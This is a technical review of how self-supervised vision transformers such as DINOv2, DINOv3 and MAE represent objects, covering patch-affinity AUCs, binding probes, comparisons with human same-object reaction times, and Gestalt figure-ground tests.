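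The area under this curve (AUC) summarises the result across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dog patch has a higher affinity to the starting patch than a randomly chosen non-dog patch does. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The single point in the example only narrows the AUC to between 0.72 and 0.98. Joining that point to the curve's two endpoints with straight lines gives 0.85.

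Because both rates are fractions of their own group, a model doesn't get a higher AUC just because most patches lie off the object. A high AUC also doesn't guarantee a clean mask. In the example, 24 patches pass and two thirds of them are on the dog. If the dog covered only 5 of the 100 patches, then at the same two rates 4 dog patches and 9 or 10 others would pass.

Adeli and colleagues found the highest AUCs in models trained with the DINO objective, and higher AUCs in deeper layers. The strength of this evidence for object structure depends on what the 80 other patches show, because a patch of dog is easier to tell from grass than from a second dog.

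In *Objects as Addresses*, Sabri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the affinity between two patch tokens shows that they lie on the same individual, rather than on two individuals of the same category. Closeness alone gave an AUC of 0.79 on COCO, because nearby patches usually belong to the same individual. To remove this cue, they matched each same-individual pair with a different-individual pair that had exactly the same horizontal and vertical separation. On the matched pairs, token affinity reached an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight models, even at each model's best layer, and DINOv2 scored 0.56. Although token affinity separates a dog from the lawn well, it is barely better than chance at telling one dog from another.

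### Training a probe to answer "same object?"

A weak cosine similarity does not prove that object information is missing, because cosine similarity uses every dimension of the tokens and can hide a signal confined to a few directions. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to look for such a signal. They tested for a property they call IsSameObject, which is whether two patches belong to the same object. Object binding is the term cognitive scientists use for joining separate features into one object.

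They took tokens from every layer of DINOv2-Large, which has 24, for images from ADE20K, a set of scenes in which people have outlined the objects. Each image gives 37 × 37 = 1,369 patches. The researchers sampled 64 of them per image at a time and trained each probe to classify the resulting pairs as same or different. With $x$ and $y$ for the two tokens, $b$ for a learned constant and $\sigma$ for the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the probes are:

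$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{linear:} \quad & \sigma(w \cdot x + w \cdot y + b) \\
\text{diagonal quadratic:} \quad & \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k x_k y_k + b\Big) \\
\text{full quadratic:} \quad & \sigma(x^\top W y + b) \\
\text{pointwise:} \quad & p \cdot q, \quad p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_c x + b), \; q = \mathrm{softmax}(W_c y + b)
\end{aligned}
$$

The linear probe scores the two patches separately and adds the scores. The diagonal probe multiplies the tokens entry by entry, so it works only if particular entries carry the signal. The full quadratic probe can multiply any entry of one token with any entry of the other. Its matrix $W$ is symmetric, so the order of the patches makes no difference. The pointwise probe assigns each patch to a category or to a numbered object, then checks whether the two assignments agree.

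A linear probe can't tell whether two patches belong to the same object, even in a very simple case. Suppose each token is a single number, +1 for patches of one dog and −1 for patches of the other. The probe computes $w(x + y) + b$, and a positive output means "same". Two patches of the first dog require $2w + b > 0$, and two patches of the second require $-2w + b > 0$. Adding these gives $b > 0$. But for one patch from each dog, the tokens cancel and the output is $b$, which would have to be negative, so no choice of $w$ and $b$ works. The product $xy$ is correct in every case, because it is +1 when the two signs agree and −1 when they don't.

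Li and colleagues found the same ranking in the real network, where the full quadratic probe beat all the others from the middle layers onward. Its advantage over the diagonal probe indicates that the signal is spread over many entries of the token. Its advantage over the pointwise probes suggests that the model encodes more than the category of each patch, and that sorting patches into fixed bins before comparing them loses information.

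At layer 18, the quadratic probe was right on 90.2% of the pairs. Always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time, because most pairs come from different objects. A rule with one learned cut-off on the distance between the two embeddings reached 77.2%, and probes built on cosine similarity were also less accurate than the quadratic probe. The quadratic probe's advantage over the simple baselines was smaller for models with other training objectives, and smallest for MAE, although Sabri and colleagues find strong information about individuals in MAE's attention heads.

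Another reason to use the quadratic form is that self-attention also multiplies two tokens through a matrix, scoring the match between a query and a key as $x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, y$. The next layer could therefore in principle compute "same object" in one step. Li and colleagues tested whether it does by using that layer's own query and key matrices as the probe and training only the constant $b$. This did worse than the trained matrix. The layer's matrices have the right form, but they compute something broader than the trained probe does.

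### Four red vehicles

To test which objects the signal distinguishes, Li and colleagues made an image with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make, and a red boat. In early layers, the probe's scores for a patch were high wherever the surface looked similar, so a red car could match the boat's red hull. In middle layers, they were high mainly on the patch's own vehicle. In later layers, they were high on all the red cars, so they no longer distinguished one car from another.

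The network can tell two identical cars apart only by their positions. If two patches had the same pixels and the same position embedding, they would produce the same query, receive the same attention weights and leave the layer as the same vector. The researchers used another probe to predict each patch's row and column from its token at different layers. Its error rose markedly at layer 21, among the layers where the two cars merged. They interpret this as the network using location to keep look-alikes separate and discarding it once it is no longer useful.

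They also placed four identical cars in one image and subtracted the tokens of one car from the matching tokens of the other three. They plotted the differences along the three directions of greatest variation and found three separate clusters, one for each of those three cars. So a handful of directions out of about a thousand is enough to tell which car a patch belongs to.

One composed image is weak evidence for a rule about layers, and Sabri and colleagues found an exception to it. They pasted two pixel-identical copies of a zebra into natural backgrounds and examined selected attention heads in layer 10 of 12 in the Base sizes of DINOv2 and DINOv3. For each patch, they computed the average position it attended to, which they call its address. All patches of one zebra had roughly the same address, and the two copies had different addresses. When the researchers moved one copy, its address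 shifted by about 4.7 patches on average, while the other copy's address shifted by about one.

The same heads explain why the cosine did so badly. A head's queries and keys are projections of the tokens, so any information in them that distinguishes individuals must already be in the tokens, but a projection can isolate a few directions and drop the rest. On the matched pairs, attention in DINOv2's best head reached an AUC of 0.80, against 0.56 for the tokens. The values in these heads carried the category better than the individual. A single head can therefore represent both "this zebra", in its queries and keys, and "zebras", in its values. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents for animals at both levels, and the results give no reason to call either one the model's real concept of an object.

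### How a good score can mislead

A probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with that of a rule that ignores the image. In Li and colleagues' test, a probe with 80% accuracy would have made only about a quarter fewer errors than always answering "different". Balancing the "same" and "different" pairs fixes this, but the average accuracy still doesn't show which pairs the probe gets right.

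Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, trained the same kind of probe on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs from ADE20K. When two patches belonged to the same object, the probe was right 97.5% of the time if the object covered 2 to 4 patches, but only 61.6% of the time if it covered 64 or more. The probe was also 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. That gap remained after matching for distance, and again for object size. A plain cosine threshold showed a gap of only 5 to 6 points, so the trained probe relied more on category than the raw similarity did.

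Distance explains most of the trouble with large objects. Singal kept object size fixed and varied the separation $d$ between two patches of the same object. The probe's probability of "same" followed the curve

$$P(d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

For DINOv3 on COCO it fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 beyond 15 patches, with $\lambda$ at about 5.5 patches and the floor $c$ at about 0.43. If the probe had found a clean marker for each object, the line would be flat, since a dog's tail belongs to the dog as much as its neck does. The decay appeared with three kinds of probe, and in CLIP as well as the DINO models. Singal concedes that some decay is expected, because neighbouring patches look alike. He puts more weight on the floor, which he links to object class. On that reading, much of what the probe detects is a mixture of whether two patches are close together and whether they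 show the same sort of thing.

Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, controlled for category and appearance by training the quadratic probe on pictures of two identical blobs, with a baseline of 50.1%. They then rotated the patches or swapped them within a blob, which breaks up its outline but keeps much else. The probes did better on whole blobs but stayed far above the baseline on scrambled ones. So a good part of the score must come from cues that don't require a coherent object, such as nearness.

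Position can also be mistaken for object structure in a cruder way, when patches are grouped by their place in the frame. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* pooled patch vectors from many photographs, sorted them into clusters and checked whether a patch's cluster depended on its place in the picture. Keys from the bottom left corner of MAE's images landed in one cluster almost regardless of what was there. Some dependence is legitimate, since sky tends to be at the top and people near the middle, but every model showed more of it than human labels do. Across models, layers and types of vector, a stronger position effect went with worse segmentation (correlation −0.59).

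This affects the choice of what to measure. *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024), a survey, recommends keys for finding objects because they localise better than queries or values, but that advice comes from work on DINO. In models trained to fill in hidden patches, position dominates the keys and queries. Position also affects the tokens of the Large versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3, and Li and colleagues found their best score in DINOv2-Large. According to the clustering study, the general claim that position fades in late layers holds mainly for contrastive models, a group in which it includes DINO. Li and colleagues did measure fading in DINOv2-Large, but with a probe for exact coordinates, and a token could lose those and still reveal that it came from the bottom edge.

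The larger a trained probe is, the more it matters that it was trained on human masks. The tokens of DINOv2-Large have 1,024 entries, so a symmetric matrix for the quadratic probe has 524,800 free weights, all fitted to outlines drawn by ADE20K's annotators. Li and colleagues penalised large weights to keep the probe simple, but a probe of this size may still learn the annotators' idea of an object by combining features that the network itself never combines. The same probe reached only 76.3% on MAE, which partly eases this concern because it shows that the probe's flexibility cannot by itself produce 90%.

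Sabri and colleagues rely on less human input. They train no classifier and use labels from 102 images only to choose the attention head and a few settings. From the chosen head's queries, they compute five numbers per patch that describe where the patch would attend if only location mattered. On held-out PASCAL VOC images, these numbers separated individual objects in DINOv2 with an AUC of 0.87. The same method applied to an untrained network gave 0.52, close to guessing, as expected from the similar comparison in the study of figure and ground in 25 models.

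They then clustered all the patches of 1,587 COCO images by these numbers, without telling the algorithm how many objects to expect. They compared the clusters with the human grouping using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and counted only patches on objects. The clusters scored 0.62, compared with 0.29 for the final tokens and 0.33 for patch coordinates alone. This is the best evidence here for instance-level discovery in the strict sense, although the masks are incomplete and the background is split into fragments.

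### Information the network may not use

A probe can also succeed on information that the network doesn't use. To test whether the network uses it, one has to change the information and look for effects.

Li and colleagues did this at layer 18. They assumed that each token is the sum of a part describing the patch's features and a part describing which object it belongs to. They treated the output of the quadratic probe's matrix as the second part, called the binding vector. They then randomly shuffled the binding vectors among the patches of an image, so that a patch of the dog might carry the vector of a patch of the lawn, and retrained simple segmentation readouts on the modified tokens. Semantic segmentation labels each patch by category, and instance segmentation labels it by individual object. The score for both is the Jaccard similarity, averaged over categories or objects.

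| Binding vectors shuffled | None | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic segmentation (%) | 44.1 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| Instance segmentation (%) | 35.1 | 31.4 | 28.2 |
| DINO training loss | 0.618 | 0.659 | 0.675 |

Instance segmentation lost a fifth of its score and semantic segmentation about a ninth, as we would expect if the vectors specifically carry information about individual objects. The results of the opposite intervention are consistent with this. When the researchers used human-annotated masks to replace each patch's binding vector with the average for its object, instance segmentation improved from 35.1% to 37.0%, while semantic segmentation fell from 44.1% to 43.6%.

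The rise in the loss is the more interesting result, because the DINO loss doesn't use human masks. It suggests that the shuffled information helps with the network's training task. The size of the rise is harder to interpret, because shuffling any sizeable component of the tokens would probably do some damage, and the experiment has no control that shuffles an equally large component unrelated to objects. The loss calculation also used the trained model as both student and teacher, and left out DINOv2's masked-patch term.

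If the network uses the signal to direct attention, patches of one object should attend to one another more. Li and colleagues compared the probe's scores at one layer with the attention weights at the next, on a picture of two identical cars and a boat. In two middle layers the correlations were 0.16 and 0.20. Both are statistically significant, but squared, they mean that the scores account for only 3% to 4% of the variation in attention. Li and colleagues reply that attention has many jobs besides binding, which is true but doesn't show that binding is more than a minor one.

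They acknowledge that cleanly splitting each token into features and binding is a simplification, and they do not claim to have shown that binding causes good performance on other tasks. They tested only segmentation, so it is unclear whether the signal helps with tasks like visual reasoning.

Sabri and colleagues intervened on a single head of DINOv2 in 215 COCO scenes with at least two people. For a patch on person A, they replaced the part of its query that determines where it attends with the same part from a patch on person B. They then measured the patch's attention to B minus its attention to A, on a scale from −1 to 1. This balance moved from −0.50 to 0.22, so the patch now attended more to person B. Random changes of the same size that left that part of the query intact moved the balance only to −0.49. This establishes that the head's separation of individuals causally depends on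 that part of the query. The effect was weaker in two later heads that also distinguish individuals, where the balance moved only from −0.36 to −0.25 and from −0.28 to −0.24, so both still favoured person A.

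## Comparing model grouping with human same-object judgements

A mask records where an annotator drew an outline, but not how easily people judge that two points in an image belong to the same object. If a model groups patches the way people do, the pairs that people find hard to judge should also be borderline for the model. Comparing difficulty is therefore a finer test of how well the model's grouping matches people's than comparing outlines.

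Psychologists use the two-dot task to measure how hard it is to tell whether two points belong to the same object. A participant sees two dots on a picture and presses one button if they are on the same object and another if they are on different objects. People rarely get it wrong, so the useful measure is how long they take.

### Why reaction time measures grouping

When people judge whether two dots lie on the same object, their attention seems to start at one dot and spread gradually over the object until it reaches the other. *How the visual brain can learn to parse images* (2026) links this spread to neurons in the visual cortex that encode the object and raise their firing rates step by step.

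*Serial grouping of 2D-image regions with object-based attention in humans* (Jeurissen, Self and Roelfsema, 2016) modelled how fast attention spreads. In its "growth-cone" model, attention advances in circular regions, each as large as the outline allows at that point. Attention would cross a dog's flank in a step or two but need many steps to travel down the tail. When 30 participants judged dots on wedge-shaped drawings, each additional region added about 22 milliseconds to their reaction times. The model explained 72% of the variation in reaction times, compared with 49% for a model based on straight-line distance.

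To check whether people are simply slower to notice a dot near an edge, Jeurissen and colleagues had another group of participants report the dot's colour instead. Distance to the edge no longer made a difference, so the delay near edges comes from grouping rather than from seeing the dot.

On colour pictures of two animals or two vehicles, however, the growth-cone model did no better than competing models. It uses only an object's outline and ignores colours, textures and inner contours. Patch tokens contain information about all three, so they are an obvious replacement for the circles.

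*Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*, the 2023 forerunner of Adeli and colleagues' study, models grouping as attention that starts at one dot and spreads to other patches through their affinities. The number of steps serves as the predicted reaction time. The best correlation with human reaction times was 0.252, and MAE did better than the original DINO. The model also got the effect of distance wrong when the dots were on different objects. Even a modest correlation is informative, though, because the predictions needed no training on human answers.

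### A benchmark of 1,020 trials

For the 2026 study, Adeli and colleagues selected COCO photographs in which one annotated object covers the centre and a second object overlaps it. One dot is always at the centre, and the other is about 3 or 6 degrees of visual angle away, on either the same object or the second one. The distances match between same-object and different-object trials, so neither a person nor a model can answer from distance alone. Sabri and colleagues also had to remove this cue from their test.

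The researchers discarded images in which a dot missed its object or the intended object was unclear. After they set aside 32 images for practice and dropped one more, 255 images remained, each in four versions, for 1,020 trials. Each of the 72 undergraduates saw every image once, in one of its four versions, so about 18 people saw each version. Participants had to keep their eyes on the central dot, and an eye tracker ended the trial if their gaze strayed by more than one degree.

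Participants were right 90% of the time, and accuracy in the four conditions differed by no more than three percentage points. They gave correct answers faster when both dots were on one object, an effect known as the same-object advantage. Greater distance between the dots slowed them only when both were on the same object, as one would expect if attention has to travel across it. They also took longer when the texture changed between the dots, when a dot was on a narrow part or near an edge, and when the picture contained several objects of the same category.

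The researchers then tested nine models. For each trial, they fed the final-layer tokens of the patches under the two dots into a small network, the readout. They trained it to answer "same" or "different" on about 30,000 other trials, generated from COCO's training images and masks. They also trained a readout of the same design to predict the average reaction time for each trial. They had no outside training set for this, so they trained it on 90% of the 1,020 trials, predicted the other 10%, and repeated this with a different 10% each time until they had a prediction for every trial.

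| Model | Training | Same/different accuracy (%) | Correlation with reaction times | Normalised correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 transformer | Self-distillation | 91.9 | 0.348 | 0.83 |
| DINOv2 transformer | Self-distillation | 89.0 | 0.324 | 0.77 |
| DINOv3 ConvNeXt | Copies a DINOv3 transformer | 86.7 | 0.321 | 0.76 |
| MAE transformer | Masked image modelling | 80.7 | 0.313 | 0.74 |
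| DINO transformer | Self-distillation | 76.5 | 0.298 | 0.71 |
| Supervised transformer | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | 72.2 | 0.247 | 0.59 |
| Supervised transformer | ImageNet only | 70.6 | 0.249 | 0.59 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | 67.4 | 0.235 | 0.56 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt | ImageNet only | 60.0 | 0.197 | 0.47 |

ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, and ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

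The researchers also measured each model's object structure with the ROC test, starting from the patch under the central dot and using only affinities. Ranking the nine models by AUC gave almost the same order as ranking them by their fit to human reaction times. The rank correlation was 0.950, as if three pairs of neighbours had swapped places. It was still 0.917 with a purely linear readout for reaction times, so the result doesn't depend on the readout's flexibility.

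### The noise ceiling

Reaction times are noisy, so even a perfect model could not predict them exactly. To estimate the highest score the noise allows, called the noise ceiling, Adeli and colleagues randomly split the participants into two halves, averaged each half's reaction times for every trial, and correlated the two sets of averages. Over 20 random splits, the correlation averaged 0.42. They measured each model's correlation with the half-group averages in the same way and divided it by 0.42 to get the normalised correlation. DINOv3's is 0.348/0.42 = 0.83, which seems to leave only a small gap to the ceiling.

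The real ceiling is higher. Each half's average is the true difficulty of a trial plus some noise, so correlating the two halves lets noise in on both sides, while a perfect model would add none of its own. Call the correlation between one half's average and the true difficulty $\rho$. If the noise in the two halves is independent, the halves correlate with each other at $\rho^2$, so

$$\rho = \sqrt{0.42} \approx 0.65$$

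This confusion is common in brain research too. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that researchers often treat the correlation between halves as the highest correlation a model can reach, when it is a limit on the share of variance a model can explain. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) takes the square root when calculating a ceiling for human ratings of images.

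DINOv3 reaches 54% of the ceiling of 0.65. It explains 12% of the variance between trials, a little under a third of the 42% that is explainable. These figures are approximate because the square-root rule is exact for ordinary correlations, and Adeli and colleagues used rank correlations. Maier and colleagues also find that the usual estimates of the ceiling are too low in various settings. If that is true here, the gap would be wider.

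The published 0.83 still means that DINOv3 predicts one half of the participants 83% as well as the other half does, which is impressive for a network that was not trained on reaction times until researchers attached the readout. The choice of ceiling also does not affect the ranking of the models.

### Copying DINOv3's affinities

Object structure and agreement with human judgements could be correlated across the nine models because of a third factor, such as training data quality. Adeli and colleagues therefore changed the affinities directly, using the same kind of loss as DINOv3's Gram anchoring.

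In DINOv3, that loss counters the degradation of the affinities in long training runs. Siméoni and colleagues noticed that from about step 200,000, segmentation scores fell while the patch tokens became more similar to the class token. This growing similarity could blur the affinities. Suppose a dog token and a grass token are vectors of length 1 at right angles, so their affinity is 0. Now add to both the same summary of the whole image, a vector of length 2 at right angles to each of them. Their affinity rises to 4/5, although the difference between them is unchanged.

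Written out, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \right\rVert_F^2$$

Each row of $X_S$ is one of the student's patch tokens, scaled to length 1, and $X_G$ holds the earlier checkpoint's patch tokens in the same form, so the two products are their Gram matrices. Siméoni and colleagues switched the loss on after a million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. On ADE20K, the score rose from 50.3 to 53.6, and to 55.7 when the earlier checkpoint processed the images at double resolution. Classification accuracy stayed at about 88%. Using the checkpoint from step 100,000 or step 200,000 worked about equally well, but using one from step 1,000,000 made the results worse, because its own affinities had already deteriorated.

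Adeli and colleagues used the same kind of loss to transfer affinities from one model to another. They retrained only the last block of each of the four supervised models, still on ImageNet's categories but with a penalty for any difference between the model's Gram matrix and that of the DINOv3 transformer. The models' same/different accuracy rose by roughly 8 to 18 points. For the two transformers, the normalised correlation with reaction times rose from 0.59 to 0.72 in one and 0.70 in the other, about the level of the original DINO. The ConvNeXt models gained less. ImageNet accuracy was the same as in copies retrained without the penalty, so the improvement didn't come from better classification.

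In a control experiment, the two supervised transformers were trained to copy DINOv3's class token instead. Their correlations stayed at 0.59 and 0.58, so a better summary of the whole image does not make a model's grouping more human-like. The helpful information must be in the patch tokens. It is less certain that the similarities between patch tokens are specifically what helps, because the researchers did not test copying DINOv3's patch tokens directly or copying the Gram matrix of a model with poor object structure.

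Since retraining a single block was enough, the earlier layers of the supervised models probably already contained much of the information about objects, and the last block only had to rearrange it so that patches of one object had similar tokens. But a transformer block of this size has about seven million weights, so it could also have computed some of that information itself. If rearrangement is the main explanation, supervised and label-free models differ less in the information they contain than their scores suggest, which would favour convergence.

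### Weak points in the comparison

The retrained models became more human-like by copying a model that was already human-like, so they do not add cases of learners arriving at human grouping on their own. The original nine models are not fully independent of each other either. The DINOv3 transformer and the DINOv3 ConvNeXt both learned to match the outputs of the same 7-billion-weight teacher. Siméoni and colleagues also used DINOv2 to sort the images from which they drew most of DINOv3's training data. The four supervised models all learned from ImageNet labels. Adeli and colleagues treat all nine as independent when they report a p-value of 0.0001 for the 0.950 correlation.

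The five models at the top of the table all learned without labels or were trained to copy a model that did. If these five ranked above the four supervised models on both measures, but the order within each group was random, the expected rank correlation would still be 0.75. The observed value is higher, so the order within the groups also contributes, but most of the correlation could come from the division between the two groups.

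Adeli and colleagues conclude that the DINO objective gives the best match to people. This holds for DINOv2 and DINOv3, but the original DINO scored 76.5%, below MAE's 80.7%, and correlated less with reaction times. Both models were trained on ImageNet without labels, and the 2023 study found the same order, so the result is probably not due to chance. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on far more images than the original and added a loss on individual patches, and DINOv3 also added Gram anchoring. Any of these changes could explain their lead. The order also depends on the test. When Siméoni and colleagues ran TokenCut on the final tokens, the original DINO found objects very well and DINOv2 failed.

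The reaction-time readout has more than a million weights, fitted to human data from 918 trials at a time. Re Depaolini and Hasson show how such a readout can mislead. They trained small readouts on frozen vision models to predict how authentic people judged AI-generated images to be, and several reached about 80% of the noise ceiling. But some of the models mostly tracked image quality instead of authenticity, and the other models that predicted well differed in which parts of an image mattered. Similarly, a reaction-time readout could predict slow responses from clutter or from an unfamiliar object at the centre, neither of which is specific to grouping.

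How Adeli and colleagues split the trials may make this worse. They describe splitting the data by trial and do not say that they kept the four trials of each image together. If they did not, nearly every test trial shared its photograph and central token with a training trial, and the readout could have learned which photographs get slow responses in general. This would probably have raised the scores of all nine models, so it casts more doubt on the size of the correlations than on the models' ranking.

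The AUC involves no training, so it does not depend on the readout, and it puts the models in nearly the same order. DINOv3's predictions also correlated with reaction times within each of the four conditions, at between 0.32 and 0.43, so the fit does not come only from separating same-object from different-object trials. A perfect mask would have an AUC of 1 but could not produce these correlations, because it would treat every same-object pair as equally easy. For the same reason, the close link between AUC and human reaction times can't continue indefinitely as AUC rises. Adeli and colleagues acknowledge this, suggesting that the most human-like models may balance object structure against finer detail.

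The benchmark also includes no untrained network or raw-pixel baseline, so it can't show how much of the fit any image-processing system would achieve. The weakest of the nine models, a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet labels, still has a correlation of 0.197, more than half of DINOv3's.

### What the match says about human-compatibility

On ordinary photographs, DINOv3's patch tokens contain enough information to separate neighbouring objects about as accurately as people do under time pressure. The ranking of cases from easy to hard is also partly the same for the model and for people. This is evidence against label-free models dividing pictures into stable regions that people would not recognise. It is better evidence than overlap with masks, because nobody chose the training objectives to reproduce reaction times.

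The choice of images limits what this comparison can show. Every image has an annotated object at its centre, and the central dot is always on it, so no trial has both dots on background such as lawn or sky. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether models and people agree about where there is no object. Adeli and colleagues also removed images in which the intended object was ambiguous, where a distinctively human way of dividing up the scene would be most likely to show. The accuracies also combine trials in which the two objects belong to the same category with trials in which they belong to different ones, such as a person and a horse, and a model can solve the different-category trials by category alone.

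People and models could find the same cases difficult without sharing a concept of an object. People were slower when the texture changed between the dots, and a model that grouped patches by texture alone would also have trouble there. Singal found that a probe's confidence decays with distance within an object. This looked like a defect in the model's object signal, but people also respond more slowly as distance increases. Both distance effects could arise because nearby parts of an object tend to look alike. The human-compatibility claim predicts agreement even where colour, texture and nearness suggest the wrong answer, but this benchmark doesn't separate those cases from the others.

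## Testing for the Gestalt cues that separate figure from ground

Artificial pictures can separate cues that usually coincide in photographs, such as colour, texture, position and shape. For example, a researcher can fill a dog's outline with the texture of gravel, or divide a picture with a curved line that leaves nothing recognisable on either side, and then see which region the model treats as the object.

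Psychologists call this decision figure-ground organisation. The side of a boundary that looks like an object is the figure, and the other side, which seems to continue behind it, is the ground. Grouping is a different problem. In the well-known drawing that can look like a vase or two faces, the areas a viewer groups together stay the same when the figure switches between the vase and the faces.

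### The cues in human vision

The Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century looked for the rules by which people organise a picture. *Directional organization and shape formation*, a paper on visual illusions, credits the psychologist Edgar Rubin with the main figure-ground cues: surroundedness, size, orientation, contrast, symmetry, convexity and parallelism. Four of these describe a region's shape. A region is surrounded if another region encloses it, as the lawn encloses the dog. It is convex if its boundary bulges outwards, symmetric if its edges mirror each other, and parallel if they stay the same distance apart, like those of a ribbon.

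Other rules concern grouping, and *Accentuation and Attention* lists continuity and closure among them. Continuity means that elements lying along a smooth line seem to belong together. Closure means that people see a complete shape even when its outline has gaps. The standard demonstration is the Kanizsa triangle, in which three black discs, each with a wedge cut out, sit at the corners of a triangle. Most people see the triangle even though its outline isn't drawn.

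The human evidence is stronger for some cues than for others. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* bases its account of the human findings largely on a 2012 review by Johan Wagemans and colleagues. People are more likely to see a surrounded region as the figure, and convex regions tend to win over concave ones. Symmetry helps people join elements into one form, but psychologists still disagree about how much it affects which region becomes the figure. Kinateder and Nelson (2017) note in *Threshold Differences on Figure and Ground* that people in recent experiments processed items on the figure better than items on the ground, although a 1923 experiment with a small red light found the opposite.

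Later work suggests that learning plays a larger part in these rules than early Gestalt psychologists thought. *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks* (Biscione and Bowers, 2022) cites a 2001 study that derived a grouping rule directly from the statistics of natural images and found that the rule predicted how well people detect contours. It also cites a 1994 finding that people more readily see a silhouette as the figure if it resembles a familiar object.

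If the Gestalt cues reflect regularities in natural scenes, a network that learns from images alone might acquire them too, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict. If they come from the wiring of the human brain, we have no particular reason to expect a vision transformer to share them.

### Probes carried over from photographs to artificial pictures

The study of 25 models tested surroundedness, convexity, symmetry and parallelism. The researchers first trained linear probes to estimate the probability that a patch belongs to the figure. They trained the probes on MSRA-10K, a collection of photographs that each show one dominant object, with a mask for it.

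The researchers trained one probe for each layer of each model, left out patches that straddle an outline, and kept the layer whose probe did best on separate photographs. They then ran the probes on artificial pictures without further training. A probe should keep working on these pictures if it relied on a signal about shape, but would fail if it relied on fur or grass.

The probes classified between 95.8% and 98.2% of patches in the photographs correctly, but the photographs were easy enough that simple rules also did well. The spatial prior, a rule that uses only a patch's place in the frame, scored 79.8%, because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. A rule that uses the true outlines and picks the figure by the area of the regions scored 92.4%.

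For the next test, the researchers kept the outlines of the photographs and filled each region with a random texture or colour. They also swapped the fillings of figure and ground, and in some pictures they split the figure into two parts with different fillings. The remaining four sets contained no photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test pictures | Probes trained on photographs, range over 25 models | Best simple rule | Best probe trained on such pictures |
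|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 95.8–98.2 | 92.4 | 98.2 |
| Photographs with random textures | 85.8–98.6 | 94.4 | 99.7 |
| Surroundedness | 78.7–98.6 | 72.1 | 99.9 |
| Convexity | 55.5–73.0 | 55.0 | 97.7 |
| Parallelism | 49.8–65.2 | 62.7 | 91.8 |
| Symmetry | 50.1–56.7 | 52.3 | 81.8 |

Random textures barely affected the best models. The probe on the Large version of BEiT-3 went from 98.1% on the photographs to 98.6%, while the probe on the Base version of FlexiViT, a model trained on ImageNet labels, fell by ten points. This is good evidence that figure-ground information in these networks does not depend only on texture. It is weaker evidence for any particular shape cue, because a rule that chooses by area scores 94.4% on the same pictures, and nine of the 25 models did worse than that. The rule has an unfair advantage, however, because it receives the true outlines and the probes do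 not.

The surroundedness pictures are more informative. Each contains a random, unrecognisable shape with background on all sides. Some shapes are small and off-centre, and others cover more than half the picture, so neither small size nor central position reliably identifies the figure. All 25 models beat every simple rule, most by a wide margin. Texture, familiarity and position can't explain this result, so the networks must have learned something about enclosure.

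Only MAE, DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3 are label-free, for a total of seven models counting the different sizes. The study's versions of BEiT had further training on ImageNet labels. The seven label-free models scored 93.3% to 96.7% on random textures, 91.8% to 96.8% on surroundedness and 60.7% to 67.7% on convexity. A model that learned from text and labels had the top scores in the first two tests, but the label-free models' scores were not much lower.

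Convexity had a much weaker effect. In these pictures, a single curved line divides the frame, and the convex side covers either 20–30% or 70–80% of it. The best probe was right 73.0% of the time, but accuracy overstates how well the probes did. They were trained with cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes, and answering "50%" for every patch gives a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Only BEiT-3-Large had a lower loss than that on the convexity pictures, at 0.683. The other probes were right more than half the time, but their confident mistakes pushed their loss above 0.693.

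The parallelism pictures show stripes of constant width. Only DINOv2-Large and BEiT-3-Large beat the simple rule. In some models, however, layers later than the selected one did considerably better, which the rule cannot explain. The symmetry pictures follow a 1928 design, with columns whose edges either mirror each other or don't. They showed no clear effect.

### Why training on convexity directly works so well

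A new probe trained on the convexity pictures reached 97.7% in the best model and at least 87.9% in every model. The tokens therefore contain information about which side of a line is convex, but the probe trained on photographs makes little use of it.

Suppose that one direction in a patch token indicates whether the patch's region is surrounded, and another indicates whether the patch lies on the convex side of the nearest edge. In photographs, the first signal separates object from background almost perfectly, so a probe trained on them gives it nearly all the weight. In a picture divided by a single curve, neither region is surrounded, so the first signal is uninformative. The second signal would give the right answer, but the probe gives it almost no weight. A new probe trained on such pictures would give the second signal most of the weight and succeed.

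The researchers conclude that convexity, symmetry and parallelism are less strongly linked to figure-ground organisation in these models than surroundedness is. That is reasonable, but the example shows that the weak link could be partly a property of the probe. If several cues agree in photographs, a linear probe needs only the most convenient one, and the rest of the network could still use the others. The high scores after direct training, on the other hand, may overstate the link. They show that the network encodes the curvature of a boundary, which is useful for many purposes, but not that it treats the convex side as an object.

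The results across layers add a little evidence. Probes on early layers did fairly well on photographs but were near chance on the artificial pictures, so they must have picked up superficial features that happen to occur with objects. Figure-ground information that survives a change of texture appears mostly in the middle layers. Larger models did better than smaller ones on most tests, as the hypothesis predicts. The training objective also affected the results.

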